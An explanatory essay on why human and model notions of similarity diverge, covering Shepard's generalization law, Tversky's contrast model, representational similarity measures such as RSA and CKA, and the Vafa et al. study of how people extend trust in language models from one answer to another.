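# How differences between human and model similarity cause oversight to fail

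## How people extend trust from tested cases to similar ones

AI oversight means deciding, from limited evidence, whether people may rely on an AI system. The overseer can be a single user, a company's test team, a regulator or another automated system. They all work in much the same way, by judging how well the system handles some cases and then trusting or distrusting it on others that seem similar. For example, a hospital that has checked a model's answers to 500 questions about drug doses may let its staff ask a 501st because the new question looks like the old ones.

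When overseers extend trust from tested questions to similar ones, they rely on their own judgement of similarity. But a model answers using a process it learned in training. That process may handle two questions differently even though any nurse would call them the same, or handle two questions the same way even though no nurse would connect them. When the model's groupings differ from the overseer's, test results can mislead the overseer about untested questions even if every result is correct.

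### Why overseers have to generalize

Nobody can test every case. An application form with only 20 yes-or-no boxes allows 1,048,576 sets of answers. A chat model accepts free text, often thousands of words long, so an overseer could not list the possible inputs, let alone check the output for each. Many of the cases that matter do not yet exist when the model is tested.

Psychologists studied how learning carries over to new situations long before chat models existed. In *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*, Shepard and Kannappan present this as a general problem in behaviour, because no situation recurs exactly and past learning is useful only if the new situation is similar enough to the old one.

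People also extend trust in machines this way. Soh, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, asked 32 participants to sort twelve household tasks for a robot by kind (picking up objects or moving around a room) and by difficulty. Each participant watched the robot either succeed or fail at two tasks from one of the resulting groups, then rated on a 7-point scale how much they trusted it with other tasks. For tasks of the same kind, the ratings differed by an average of 0.28 points from the rating for the task they had just seen. For tasks of the other kind, the average difference was 1.78 points. The demonstration also changed trust in the other kind of task, but by less. The same pattern appeared with a simulated self-driving car. The experimenters had programmed every success and failure in advance, so the ratings cannot show whether the robot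 deserved the trust.

### Shepard's law

In 1987 the psychologist Roger Shepard proposed a law for how far people and animals carry a lesson from one thing to another. Picture every object as a point in a "psychological space", in which things that a person finds alike lie close together. Someone who has learned that one object has a certain property will expect the same of a second object with a strength of roughly

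g(d) = e^(−μd)

where d is the distance between the two points and μ sets how quickly the expectation fades. Each equal step away cuts it by the same proportion. If one step halves it, two steps leave a quarter and three an eighth.

Shepard derived this curve from the following problem. Someone eats an unfamiliar berry and finds it edible. The berry belongs to a natural kind whose members are all edible. That kind fills a region of the space, but the eater does not know how large the region is or where its edges are. The chance that a second berry is edible is the chance that a region containing the first berry also contains the second.

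The calculation is short in one dimension, where the region is an interval of length s. If the interval contains the first berry and is equally likely to be in any position around it, it also contains a berry at distance d with probability (s − d)/s, or zero if s is smaller than d. The eater doesn't know the length, so has to average this probability over all possible lengths. Suppose the eater starts with the maximum-entropy distribution μe^(−μs), which assumes the least about length and has a mean of 1/μ. Long intervals are more likely than short ones to contain the first berry, which changes the weight on each length to μ²se^(−μs). The average is then the integral of μ²se^(−μs) × (s − d)/s from s = d upward, which equals e^(−μd). With a mean length of 10 units, a berry 5 units away has a 61% chance of being edible and one 20 units away has a 14% chance. As Shepard and Kannappan note, other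 reasonable starting assumptions give nearly the same curve.

For decades the evidence came mostly from small sets of simple stimuli such as colours, shapes and Morse code signals. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on photographs, with 120 each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They used existing ratings of how similar the pictures were, and newly asked people about an invented property, such as how likely the animal in one picture was to have a certain enzyme if the animal in the other had it. Across 605,019 judgements the exponential curve fitted well, with an average correlation of 0.96 after a correction for noise. The distances come from the same judgements as the curve, but the scaling method makes the test less circular because it assumes only that similarity falls as distance grows, not that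 it falls exponentially.

In their data, the similarity ratings and the enzyme ratings correlated at 0.71 for animals, 0.55 for fruits and only 0.36 for vegetables. Noise in the ratings probably lowered these correlations somewhat. Even so, how alike two things look is an imperfect guide to how far people expect a hidden property to carry over from one to the other. This matters for overseers because whether a model will answer correctly is also a hidden property.

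Shepard's law describes how quickly a person's expectations fade as cases seem less similar to that person. For berries, this sense of similarity is a decent guide. Shepard's explanation was that natural selection shaped it so that natural kinds form fairly regular regions. No comparable process has fitted human perception to the errors of neural networks. An overseer's trust may therefore follow Shepard's curve perfectly and still be wrong, because the model's success does not decline with similarity as the overseer perceives it.

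### Why there is no single human measure of similarity

So far we have treated similarity as a distance, but *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) gives evidence that human judgements break the rules any distance must obey. One of these rules is that the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a. When Tversky asked 69 students which of two phrases they would rather use, 66 chose "North Korea is similar to Red China" and 3 chose the reverse. Two other groups rated the similarity of 21 pairs of countries, with the order of each pair reversed between the groups. On average, they judged the less prominent country more similar to the prominent one than the reverse.

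Tversky's alternative, the contrast model, describes each object as a set of features. If a has the features A and b has the features B, then

S(a, b) = θf(A ∩ B) − αf(A − B) − βf(B − A)

Shared features raise similarity, and features that only one of the objects has lower it. The function f measures how much the features stand out. The weight θ applies to shared features, α to those only a has, and β to those only b has. People who ask how similar a is to b attend mostly to a, so α exceeds β and swapping a and b changes the result. In oversight, this suggests that someone who has tested a model on a textbook case and then considers an odd variant will see more resemblance between the two than someone who tested the variant first and then considers the textbook case.

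How similar two cases seem also depends on which other cases are present. Tversky asked people which of three countries was most like Austria. When the options were Sweden, Hungary and Poland, 49% chose Sweden and 36% Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, 14% chose Sweden and 60% Hungary. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt (1997), in *Similarity in context*, found that people rated a target as more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A, a result that no fixed set of distances can produce. A test suite is also a context of this kind, so adding French questions to it may make the English ones look more alike.

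The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar is uninformative until the speaker names the respect in which they are similar. Any two things share some property, so the bare claim that they are similar is always true. Counting shared properties doesn't help, because if every set of objects counts as a property, every pair of objects in a universe of n objects shares the same number of properties, 2^(n−2). Once someone does name the respect, as in "both are red", adding that the things are similar gives no further information. The essay is available in French as Goodman (2020), *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*; the bibliography at Philosophie.ch dates the English original to 1970 and its reprint to 1972.

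Goodman gives the example of three glasses. The first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both liquids are colourless, but someone who wants a drink should group the first with the third because both hold water.

Prediction also depends on the respect in which cases are similar. Many curves run through the same set of data points, and each gives a different next point, so assuming that the future will be like the past doesn't rule out any of them. People can usually still make a prediction because they know something about the property in question. *The Language of Generalization*, by Tessler and the psychologist Noah Goodman (2016), gives the example of someone who sees several two-legged members of an unknown species and expects the rest to have two legs. Seeing one member with broken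 wings would give that person much less reason to expect broken wings in the others.

This is also the usual reply to Nelson Goodman: context normally supplies the respect in which two things are compared, and within a fixed context similarity can be precise and useful. The reply is good, but it requires the overseer to judge similarity in the respect that counts in oversight, which is whether the model will succeed on both cases. A person cannot tell that from reading the two questions.

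### What it means for two cases to be alike to a model

A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, its activations. That list is the model's representation of the input. Researchers who treat the list as the coordinates of a point call it an embedding, and they can then measure how close two inputs lie. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

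cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It is the same whichever vector comes first, so it cannot capture the asymmetry in the similarity judgments of Tversky's students. Representational similarity analysis extends the idea by comparing a table of dissimilarities from people with one from a model.

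Two cases can also be alike in the model's behaviour, meaning here that it tends to succeed on both or fail on both. This can differ from similarity in the model's embedding. In a toy model, for example, each embedding might have two numbers, and the answer might depend only on the sign of the second. The inputs (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) then have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but the model gives them opposite answers. The inputs (10, 1) and (−10, 1) have a cosine similarity of −0.98, but it gives them the same answer. Goodman's point applies to machines too, because the cosine depends on every coordinate while the answer may depend on only one. Closeness in an embedding can therefore suggest how a model will behave, but someone still has to check the behaviour.

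### Two mismatches and what they cost

Human and model similarity can come apart in two directions.

- **Cases alike to people but different to the model.** The overseer tests one case and trusts the system on its apparent twin, where the behaviour changes.
- **Cases different to people but alike to the model.** A fault, or a change that developers make in one area, carries over to another where nobody thought to look. A test suite can also be less varied than it seems, since ten tests that the model handles by one route may pass or fail together and give little more evidence than one.

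Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on each of two cases, and the outcomes have correlation r. If it succeeds on the first case, the chance that it fails on the second is 0.2 × (1 − r). If it fails on the first, that chance is 0.2 + 0.8r.

| Correlation r | Second case fails after a success | Second case fails after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 28% |
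| 0 | 20% | 20% |

An overseer who finds the two cases nearly identical might assume r = 0.9. After seeing the model succeed on the first case, this overseer expects it to fail on the second 2% of the time. If r is really 0.1, it fails 18% of the time. Over 1,000 such pairs, the model succeeds on the first case about 800 times, and in those pairs it fails on the second case about 144 times instead of the expected 16. The assumed r is a simple stand-in for what researchers call the human generalization function, the rule by which a person who has seen one answer revises the belief that the next will be correct.

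The last column shows the opposite mistake. An overseer who sees the model fail on one case and thinks a second case is barely related (r = 0.1) expects it to fail on the second 28% of the time. If the model actually handles both cases the same way and r is 0.9, it fails on the second 92% of the time.

Average accuracy is 80% in every row of the table, so an overseer cannot tell from a benchmark score which row applies. A better score does not by itself bring the assumed correlation closer to the real one.

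### Telling a mismatch from an ordinary error

Not every surprising failure is a mismatch of similarity. Models make mistakes for duller reasons, and each suspected case needs the same three questions:

1. What did the overseer observe?
2. What did the overseer infer from resemblance, without observing it?
3. Does the model's own grouping of cases explain the failure better than low average accuracy or random variation does?

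The third is the hardest to answer. A model that gets half of all questions wrong will fail on many that resemble a tested one, however it groups questions. Evidence for a mismatch between human and model similarity has to show a pattern that low accuracy alone would not produce, such as failures that fall mostly on one side of a distinction people don't notice, or that correlate more strongly with distances in the model's embeddings than with people's judgements of similarity.

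Tests of whether rewording a question changes a model's answer also need to measure how often the answer changes when the same question is repeated, because many models choose their words partly by chance. Suppose a model reverses its advice on 15% of questions when someone rewords them and on 14% when someone repeats them unchanged. Rewording then accounts for about one percentage point, so the 15% figure alone would overstate how differently the model treats questions that seem alike to people.

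## Measuring whether people and models find the same things alike

Showing that an oversight failure happened because people and the model judge similarity differently requires comparing how each groups cases. Researchers who compare brains with neural networks have worked on this problem for nearly two decades, and overseers can borrow their methods. Most of these methods produce a single score, which can be high even when people and the model disagree about the pair of cases an overseer cares about.

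### Representational similarity analysis

A person's similarity ratings and a model's activations have no units in common, so nobody can compare them directly. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues proposed in 2008, compares distances within each system instead. If people find A closer to B than to C, RSA checks whether A also lies closer to B than to C in the model. It has four steps:

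1. Choose N items, such as photographs or questions.
2. Ask people how alike the items in each pair are. Average the answers, turn them into dissimilarities (for example, by subtracting each average from the top of the rating scale) and enter them in a table with one row and one column per item.
3. Run the same items through the model and record its activations at one layer. Fill in a second table with a distance for each pair of embeddings, such as 1 minus their cosine similarity.
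4. Take the N(N − 1)/2 numbers on one side of each table's diagonal, list them in the same order and calculate the correlation between the two lists.

The general definition in *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, does not specify how to measure similarity within each system or how to compare the two resulting lists. Researchers therefore choose the layer, the distance and the type of correlation, and each choice can change the result.

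### How a high score can hide one pair

Suppose a clinic tests a chatbot with five questions. Question A is about the adult dose of paracetamol, B the child's dose of paracetamol, C the adult dose of ibuprofen, D the side effects of ibuprofen, and E the clinic's opening hours. These invented rankings order pairs of questions by similarity, with 1 as the most similar.

| Pair | Rank for people | Rank for the model | Squared difference |
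|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 6 | 25 |
| A–C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C–D | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B–C | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| A–D | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| B–D | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| D–E | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| C–E | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| A–E | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| B–E | 10 | 10 | 0 |

People rank the two paracetamol questions as most alike, but for the model that pair comes sixth. The next five pairs each move up one place and the last four agree. For m pairs without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is

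ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The squared differences add up to 30, so ρ = 1 − 180/990 = 0.82.

People and the model rank only one pair of questions very differently, the adult dose and the child's dose, and most researchers would call their overall agreement strong. But a pharmacist who has checked the adult dose, and trusts the chatbot with the child's dose because the questions look so alike, is relying on the similarity of that very pair.

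With more items, a single pair affects the correlation even less. A hundred items make 4,950 pairs. If the pair people found most alike came last for the model, and every other pair moved up one place, the correlation would still be 0.999.

Overseers can guard against this by listing the pairs whose ranks differ most, or by using a measure based only on close neighbours. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) describe one such measure, mutual k-nearest neighbours, in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*. It gives the share of each item's k closest neighbours that are the same in both systems. With k = 1, people and the model in the example agree on the nearest neighbour of C, D and E but not of A or B. The score is therefore 0.6, which shows the disagreement more clearly than 0.82.

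### Centered kernel alignment

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is another common measure, used mostly to compare two networks or a network and a brain. Put the first system's embeddings in a matrix X with one row per item, and the second system's in Y. Subtract from each column its own average. Then K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ are tables of dot products between items, and

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

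where each sum runs over all cells. This is the cosine similarity between the two tables, each written out as one long list. It runs from 0 to 1. The resemblance to RSA is no accident: The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* gives the two as an example of popular measures that are more closely related than most people realize.

CKA does not change when all the embeddings are shifted by the same amount, scaled by the same factor, or rotated or reflected together. This is reasonable because the next layer of a network can undo a rotation by adjusting its weights. CKA also gives little weight to features that vary only slightly, which is a bigger problem because such a feature can determine the model's answer.

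CKA can be close to 1 even when one model's embeddings lack the information that determines the other's answers. In the toy model, only the sign of the second number determines the answer. Say it embeds four inputs as (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), and a second model's embeddings have the same first numbers but always have 0 as the second. CKA between the two models is 0.99995, but the first model gives opposite answers to the first two inputs, while the second model gives those inputs identical embeddings.

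Trained networks show a similar effect under RSA. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) trained small networks to output two features of varying difficulty. Two networks that computed whether a sum was odd or even, over different sets of inputs, looked less alike than either did to a network that computed only simple features. The simple features accounted for more of the variation in the activations, so they dominated the distances between them.

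A separate problem is that small test sets can inflate CKA scores. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the standard formula can reach its maximum on independent random data, depending on the ratio of items to activations. When activations far outnumber items, random embeddings are all nearly perpendicular, so both similarity tables show each item as similar only to itself. A "debiased" version of CKA corrects for this and is the better choice for comparing, for example, 50 test questions across a layer with thousands of activations.

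Even a valid similarity score does not show which features two systems share. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) splits activations into separate features and matches them between models. Annotators saw images that strongly activated a feature in one model, then chose which of two sets of images belonged to the matching feature. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for features with high alignment scores as for features with low ones. The method needs activations from both systems, so it cannot compare a model with a table of human ratings.

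### Agreement that comes from the test items

Two systems can also have matching tables for unrelated reasons. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, imagine one system that responds only to how objects reflect light and another that responds only to their shape. Glossy balloons and light bulbs are alike in both respects, while dogs and light bulbs differ in both. The two systems would get a high RSA score on these objects although they share no features.

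The researchers then produced the effect in real networks. They trained one classifier normally on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and others of the same design on altered copies in which the position of a single pixel revealed the category. For one of these networks, they chose the ten pixel positions so that the distances between them followed the normal network's distances between categories.

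That network classified images perfectly with the pixel and at close to chance without it, so it relied on the pixel instead of the objects. On test images with the pixel, its RSA score with the normal network was still close to the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions did not follow the normal network's distances. All the altered networks scored low on test images without the pixel.

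A similar trick worked with brain data. The researchers added a small patch to the images from an experiment on macaques and trained a network that depended entirely on the patch. This network's RSA score with the monkeys' visual cortex matched that of a network trained on ordinary photographs.

Real photographs don't contain such carefully placed clues, so in a further study Dujmović and colleagues placed the pixels using only the hierarchy of the categories, with animate things nearer to each other than to inanimate things, and faces nearer to each other than to bodies. This placement matched a normal network's similarity score with recordings from human brains, whereas random positions scored significantly lower. Many ordinary features follow the same hierarchy. For example, dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in colour and texture as well as in shape.

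This makes it plausible that some published scores reflect such coincidences, but it doesn't establish that any particular one does. Dujmović and colleagues still consider RSA useful for testing a specific hypothesis, such as whether brightness explains a pattern of responses. A score applies only to the items used to compute it, which is a practical problem for oversight. If deployment brings cases in which shape and texture no longer go together, a score from photographs in which they did is little help.

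### Different measures, different conclusions

Bo and colleagues compared 19 vision models using eight measures of representational similarity. One was Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of embeddings to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. Another was linear predictivity, which measures how well a weighted sum of one model's activations predicts another's. On one image set, Procrustes distance clearly separated trained networks from untrained ones, but linear predictivity did not noticeably separate them. A third measure was better at separating networks by architecture.

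The study then compared the models' classifications on 20 datasets to check which representational measures tracked behaviour. The behavioural measures agreed with each other more than the representational ones did. CKA and Procrustes distance matched behavioural similarity best, while linear predictivity, a measure widely used in neuroscience, matched it only moderately. This is a good reason to prefer them to linear predictivity, although the study compared models with other models and not with people.

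A low score can mislead too. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) describes four artificial neurons that encode a direction on a circle. Each responds most strongly to one preferred direction, and the four preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. Turning all four by the same angle φ still lets a linear readout recover the encoded direction perfectly. But the similarity between the embeddings of two inputs 90 degrees apart is sin φ × cos φ, which is 0 when φ is 0 and 0.5 when φ is 45 degrees. For four inputs at 90-degree intervals, CKA between those two versions is 0.82, although they carry the same information.

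*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) reports similar findings for trained networks. The probability that two representations supported nearly equal accuracy approached 1 as their representational similarity approached 1, but accuracy was often nearly equal even when similarity was low. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) is more cautious about high scores, because a measure may ignore a difference that matters, as CKA does in the toy example. A near-perfect score is therefore reassuring only if the measure accounts for the features that determine the model's answers.

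### Fitting a model to human judgements

A model's raw embeddings often predict human similarity judgements only moderately well. Researchers therefore commonly fit a linear transformation, which reweights and mixes the model's features to bring its similarities closer to people's. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, 2025) tested whether the model that predicts best after fitting is the right one.

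Researchers fitted each of 20 vision models to 4.5 million human choices of the odd one out among three photographs. They then used one fitted model at a time to generate artificial choices, with as much random variation as people show. Next they fitted all 20 original models from scratch to these artificial choices and checked which model best predicted new artificial choices. A perfect method would always identify the model that had generated the data, while guessing would identify it 5% of the time.

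Fitting with 100,000 choices identified the model that had generated the data less than half the time. Fitting with 4.2 million choices still identified it less than 80% of the time. The errors were systematic, and the comparison often picked one version of CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model, when another model had generated the data. Allowing less fitting made the correct model easier to identify but made predictions about people less accurate. Avitan and Golan point out that real comparisons are harder still, because none of the candidates is the human mind that produced the judgements.

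Fitting also causes a problem for oversight, because the fitted transformation is part of the analysis, not the model that people use. A high score after fitting shows that the model's features contain enough information to reproduce human similarity judgements, but not that the model relies on those similarities when it answers.

### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

Many of these comparisons start from cosine similarity, which has its own weakness. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies matrix factorization, a common method in recommender systems. The method learns an embedding for each user and item, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their embeddings.

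Suppose a recommender system gives two films the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their cosine similarity is 0. If we divide the second number of every film's embedding by 10 and multiply the second number of every user's by 10, every dot product between a user and a film stays the same, and so does every recommendation. But the films' cosine similarity is now 0.98. Rescaling the first numbers instead gives −0.98. If training doesn't determine which of these versions the system learns, we can't use the cosine to tell how similarly it treats the two films.

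Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts this result but attributes it to the training method. If embeddings must have length 1, nobody can rescale individual coordinates in this way, and cosine ranks neighbours in the same order as ordinary distance. The argument is sound for models whose training suits cosine similarity. But changing the length of the film embeddings after training would not help, because cosine ignores length. An overseer therefore needs to know how developers trained an embedding model before using its cosines as evidence. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) gives a way to check whether cosine similarity is reliable for a given text model.

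### Comparing behaviour instead

Overseers can avoid many of these problems by comparing what people and models do. The best-known behavioural measure is error consistency, which shows whether two systems get the same items right and wrong more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, give the formula as

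EC = (p_obs − p_exp) / (1 − p_exp)

Here p_obs is the share of items that both systems get right or both get wrong. The share expected by chance is p_exp = p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B), where p_A and p_B are the two accuracies. If a person and a model each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, with 70 that both get right and 10 that both get wrong, then p_obs is 0.80, p_exp is 0.68 and error consistency is 0.375.

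Error consistency does not depend on embeddings or on the choice of layer, but it does not take into account which wrong answers the systems give. A system that mistakes bears for cats and one that mistakes bears for books can score the same. Xu and colleagues therefore propose misclassification agreement, which measures how often two systems give the same wrong answer on items both get wrong, again corrected for chance. They also propose a version that compares the overall pattern of errors in each category, for when results on individual items are unavailable.

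On distorted images, human-model pairs generally had the weakest alignment on these measures. Across pairs of models, the behavioural measures correlated well with CKA and other representational measures, but the study had no internal data from people to test whether the same holds for humans. Xu and colleagues also warn that their measures may be unreliable when systems are nearly perfect, because there are few errors to compare. This limits the measures' use with the strongest models, which make few mistakes on many standard tests.

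*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) identifies another fault in error consistency. A difference in accuracy between two observers limits their score, however similar their methods. If their accuracies differ by 30 percentage points, the score cannot exceed 0.45. A shared bias towards one category can also raise the score.

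Decision variable correlation compares two systems using only the parts of their internal activations that matter for a task. For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, researchers find the direction in each system's activations that best separates the two. An image's position along that direction measures how strongly the activations indicate one category over the other. The decision variable correlation is the correlation between the two systems' positions for the same images. A feature that varies a lot but doesn't help to tell cars from planes has little influence on it.

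They applied the method to recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques, which had seen 3,200 images in eight categories. The two monkeys' decision variables correlated with each other at about 0.57, while the average correlation between monkeys and 43 image models was 0.29. Models with higher accuracy on the standard ImageNet test tended to match the monkeys less, with a correlation of −0.70. Earlier work using another measure, Brain-Score, had found that more accurate models matched the brain better, at least until accuracy became high. So researchers can reach opposite conclusions about whether more accurate models are more brain-like, depending on the measure they use.

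The 0.57 is a rough benchmark because it comes from only two monkeys, with about 100 neurons recorded from each, and Qian and colleagues caution against generalizing to humans. The method also assumes that a brain or model combines its activations in the best linear way for the task, which may not be how it decides. Results for cars and planes may not hold for other tasks.

Behavioural and task-relevant measures get closer to what an overseer needs, but they compare two systems on the same item, whereas the overseer has to judge one system on two different items. A person and a chatbot could have high error consistency across 100 questions about medicines without showing whether a correct answer on the adult dose makes a correct answer on the child's dose more likely. Testing this requires recording the chatbot's results on many such pairs and comparing them with what people expected after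 seeing the first answer.

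## Predicting a model's next answer from one observed answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and then asked them about the first question again.

### The human generalization function

Write f for the model, x′ for the question whose answer a person has seen, and x for the question the person is wondering about. At first the person gives the model a probability b(x | f) of answering x correctly. After seeing the answer to x′, the person gives it a probability b(x | x′, f). The rule that produces this second belief is the human generalization function. The change it makes is

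Δ = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

Suppose someone thinks a chatbot has a 60% chance of answering a metabolism question correctly, then sees it get a chemistry question wrong and lowers the estimate to 45%, so Δ is −15 percentage points. Someone who stays at 60% has treated the two questions as unrelated.

These beliefs matter because they affect what people use the model for. On a benchmark, the list of questions is fixed, and the score is Σ p(x) t(x, f(x)), where p(x) is the weight of each question and t is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In ordinary use, people choose the questions, and their choice depends on what they think the model can do. Vafa and colleagues therefore define human-deployed performance as

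Σ h(x | f) t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of the model's use that goes to question x. One simple version is that people use the model for every question on which their belief exceeds some threshold, such as 90%.

### How a better model can do worse in use

Because h depends on the model, a model that is at least as good as another on every question can still perform worse once people decide what to use it for. In an example from Vafa and colleagues, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first. A user who tries both correctly concludes that the first can do only arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the second can do all three. With 100 questions of each kind, the results are as follows.

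| | Arithmetic model | Calculus model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 300 questions | 33% | 67% |
| Questions people use it for | 100 | 300 |
| Right answers in use | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong answers in use | 0 | 100 |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% |

The same reversal is possible for any two models where one correctly answers every question the other does, as long as the better one makes at least one mistake and the worse one gets something right. This is because people might use the better model only for a question it gets wrong, and the worse model only for a question it gets right. This argument doesn't show how often reversals happen.

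Accuracy in use also doesn't measure how much work gets done. The calculus model gives twice as many right answers as the arithmetic model. If each right answer adds 1 to a model's value and each wrong one subtracts c, the arithmetic model is worth 100 and the calculus model 200 − 100c. The arithmetic model is better only if c is above 1, meaning that a mistake does more harm than a right answer does good. That is plausible for drug doses but not for a list of possible slogans.

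The economics paper *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a model can be very good on average and still hard to use productively if users can't tell where it is reliable. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

### What people conclude from one answer

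For their survey, Vafa and colleagues took 16,347 questions from 79 tasks. Of these tasks, 57 came from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions on subjects from law to chemistry. The other 22 came from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles and other tasks chosen because language models did poorly on them. Respondents knew that a language model had given the answers, but not which one. Each respondent judged 15 pairs of questions.

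In a pilot with random pairs, most pairs did not change people's beliefs. This makes sense, since few people would expect a model to be good at arithmetic because it answered a question about a television comedy correctly. To find more informative pairs, the researchers ran the survey in seven rounds. After each round, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change beliefs, and drew most of the next round from the top tenth of its ranking. The final collection has 18,972 examples, with a far higher share of pairs that people find related than a random sample would have.

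The researchers then tested how well methods could predict from the questions whether a belief would change. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random question pair that changed beliefs above a random one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5. A method that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and adding whether both questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69. BERT, given the text of the questions, did best with 0.81, while GPT-4, given ten examples, scored 0.64.

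People's inferences are therefore fairly regular, and they depend on more than the subject of the questions. But the 492 pairs in the final test came from the top and bottom 1% of the ranking the researchers used to choose pairs, so the AUC might well be lower on the less clear-cut pairs in between.

Wrong answers changed people's beliefs more than right ones. Across 10,000 random pairs of questions, BERT predicted an average chance of a change of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about colour hardly affected the predicted trust in the model's answer to a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer did affect it. This suggests that people judge a model partly by how hard they find the questions.

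### Why GPT-4 fell from first to last

The next step was to compare these beliefs with the real answers of eight models. For a single pair of questions, Vafa and colleagues used the score

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where y is 1 if the model answers x correctly and 0 if it does not, and b is the person's belief after seeing the answer to x′. Confidence in a right answer earns points, and so does doubt about a wrong one. The number α sets how much wrong answers count. It corresponds to a threshold for using the model, because someone who gains 1 from a right answer and loses α from a wrong one should use the model only when b is at least α/(1 + α). With α = 1 the threshold is 50%, with α = 9 it is 90%, and with α = 99 it is 99%.

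They averaged the score over 500 random pairs and divided by the highest possible total, so a perfect score is 1. These are the results for four of the eight models.

| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at the 50% and 90% thresholds and the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, which does the most harm where mistakes have serious consequences.

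The evidence for this reversal is weak. At the 99% threshold, all eight scores lie between 0.379 and 0.392, and the published table has no error margins. A wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one at this threshold, so the score is close to 1 minus the average confidence on questions the model got wrong. That confidence is about 61% for Alpaca and 62% or 63% for GPT-4. If GPT-4 missed a fifth of the questions, its average comes from only about 100 pairs. If confidence typically varied by 20 points from pair to pair, chance could move that average by 2 points, which is more than the gap between the best and worst models.

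Differences in accuracy alone could also explain the order of the models. Suppose people give a model a 65% chance of getting the next question right after a right answer and 50% after a wrong one, and that its success on one question is unrelated to its success on the next. A model that gets 80% of questions right will usually have just given a right answer, so people's average confidence on the questions it misses is 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 50% = 62%. For a model that gets 40% right, the figure is 56%. The more accurate model therefore scores lower at the 99% threshold, even though neither model groups questions in a surprising way.

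A person can score low at the 99% threshold without being overconfident. Someone who correctly gave the first of these imaginary models an 80% chance on every question would score only about 0.22. Vafa and colleagues found similar results with cross-entropy, another way of scoring probabilities, so the pattern does not depend entirely on this formula. But random pairs from 79 tasks are mostly unrelated, so they are a poor test of whether people misjudge related pairs.

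The beliefs in this comparison were also estimated rather than taken directly from people. BERT predicted whether a belief would change, and the researchers used survey averages to estimate what it would change to. No respondent decided whether to use GPT-4 or Alpaca.

### Better evidence of a mismatch

Individual failures from the survey are more persuasive. In one pair, Llama-2 (70B) correctly worked out Claire's position after a series of swaps among football players. Respondents who saw this became more confident that the model would solve an almost identical puzzle about Alice, which it got wrong. In another pair, the model correctly answered an economics question that involved a calculation, then failed at plain arithmetic. For these pairs, we know what people saw and what they inferred, and the inference was reasonable. But the researchers picked the pairs as illustrations, so they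 cannot show how often such inferences fail or whether the model's own grouping of questions caused the failures.

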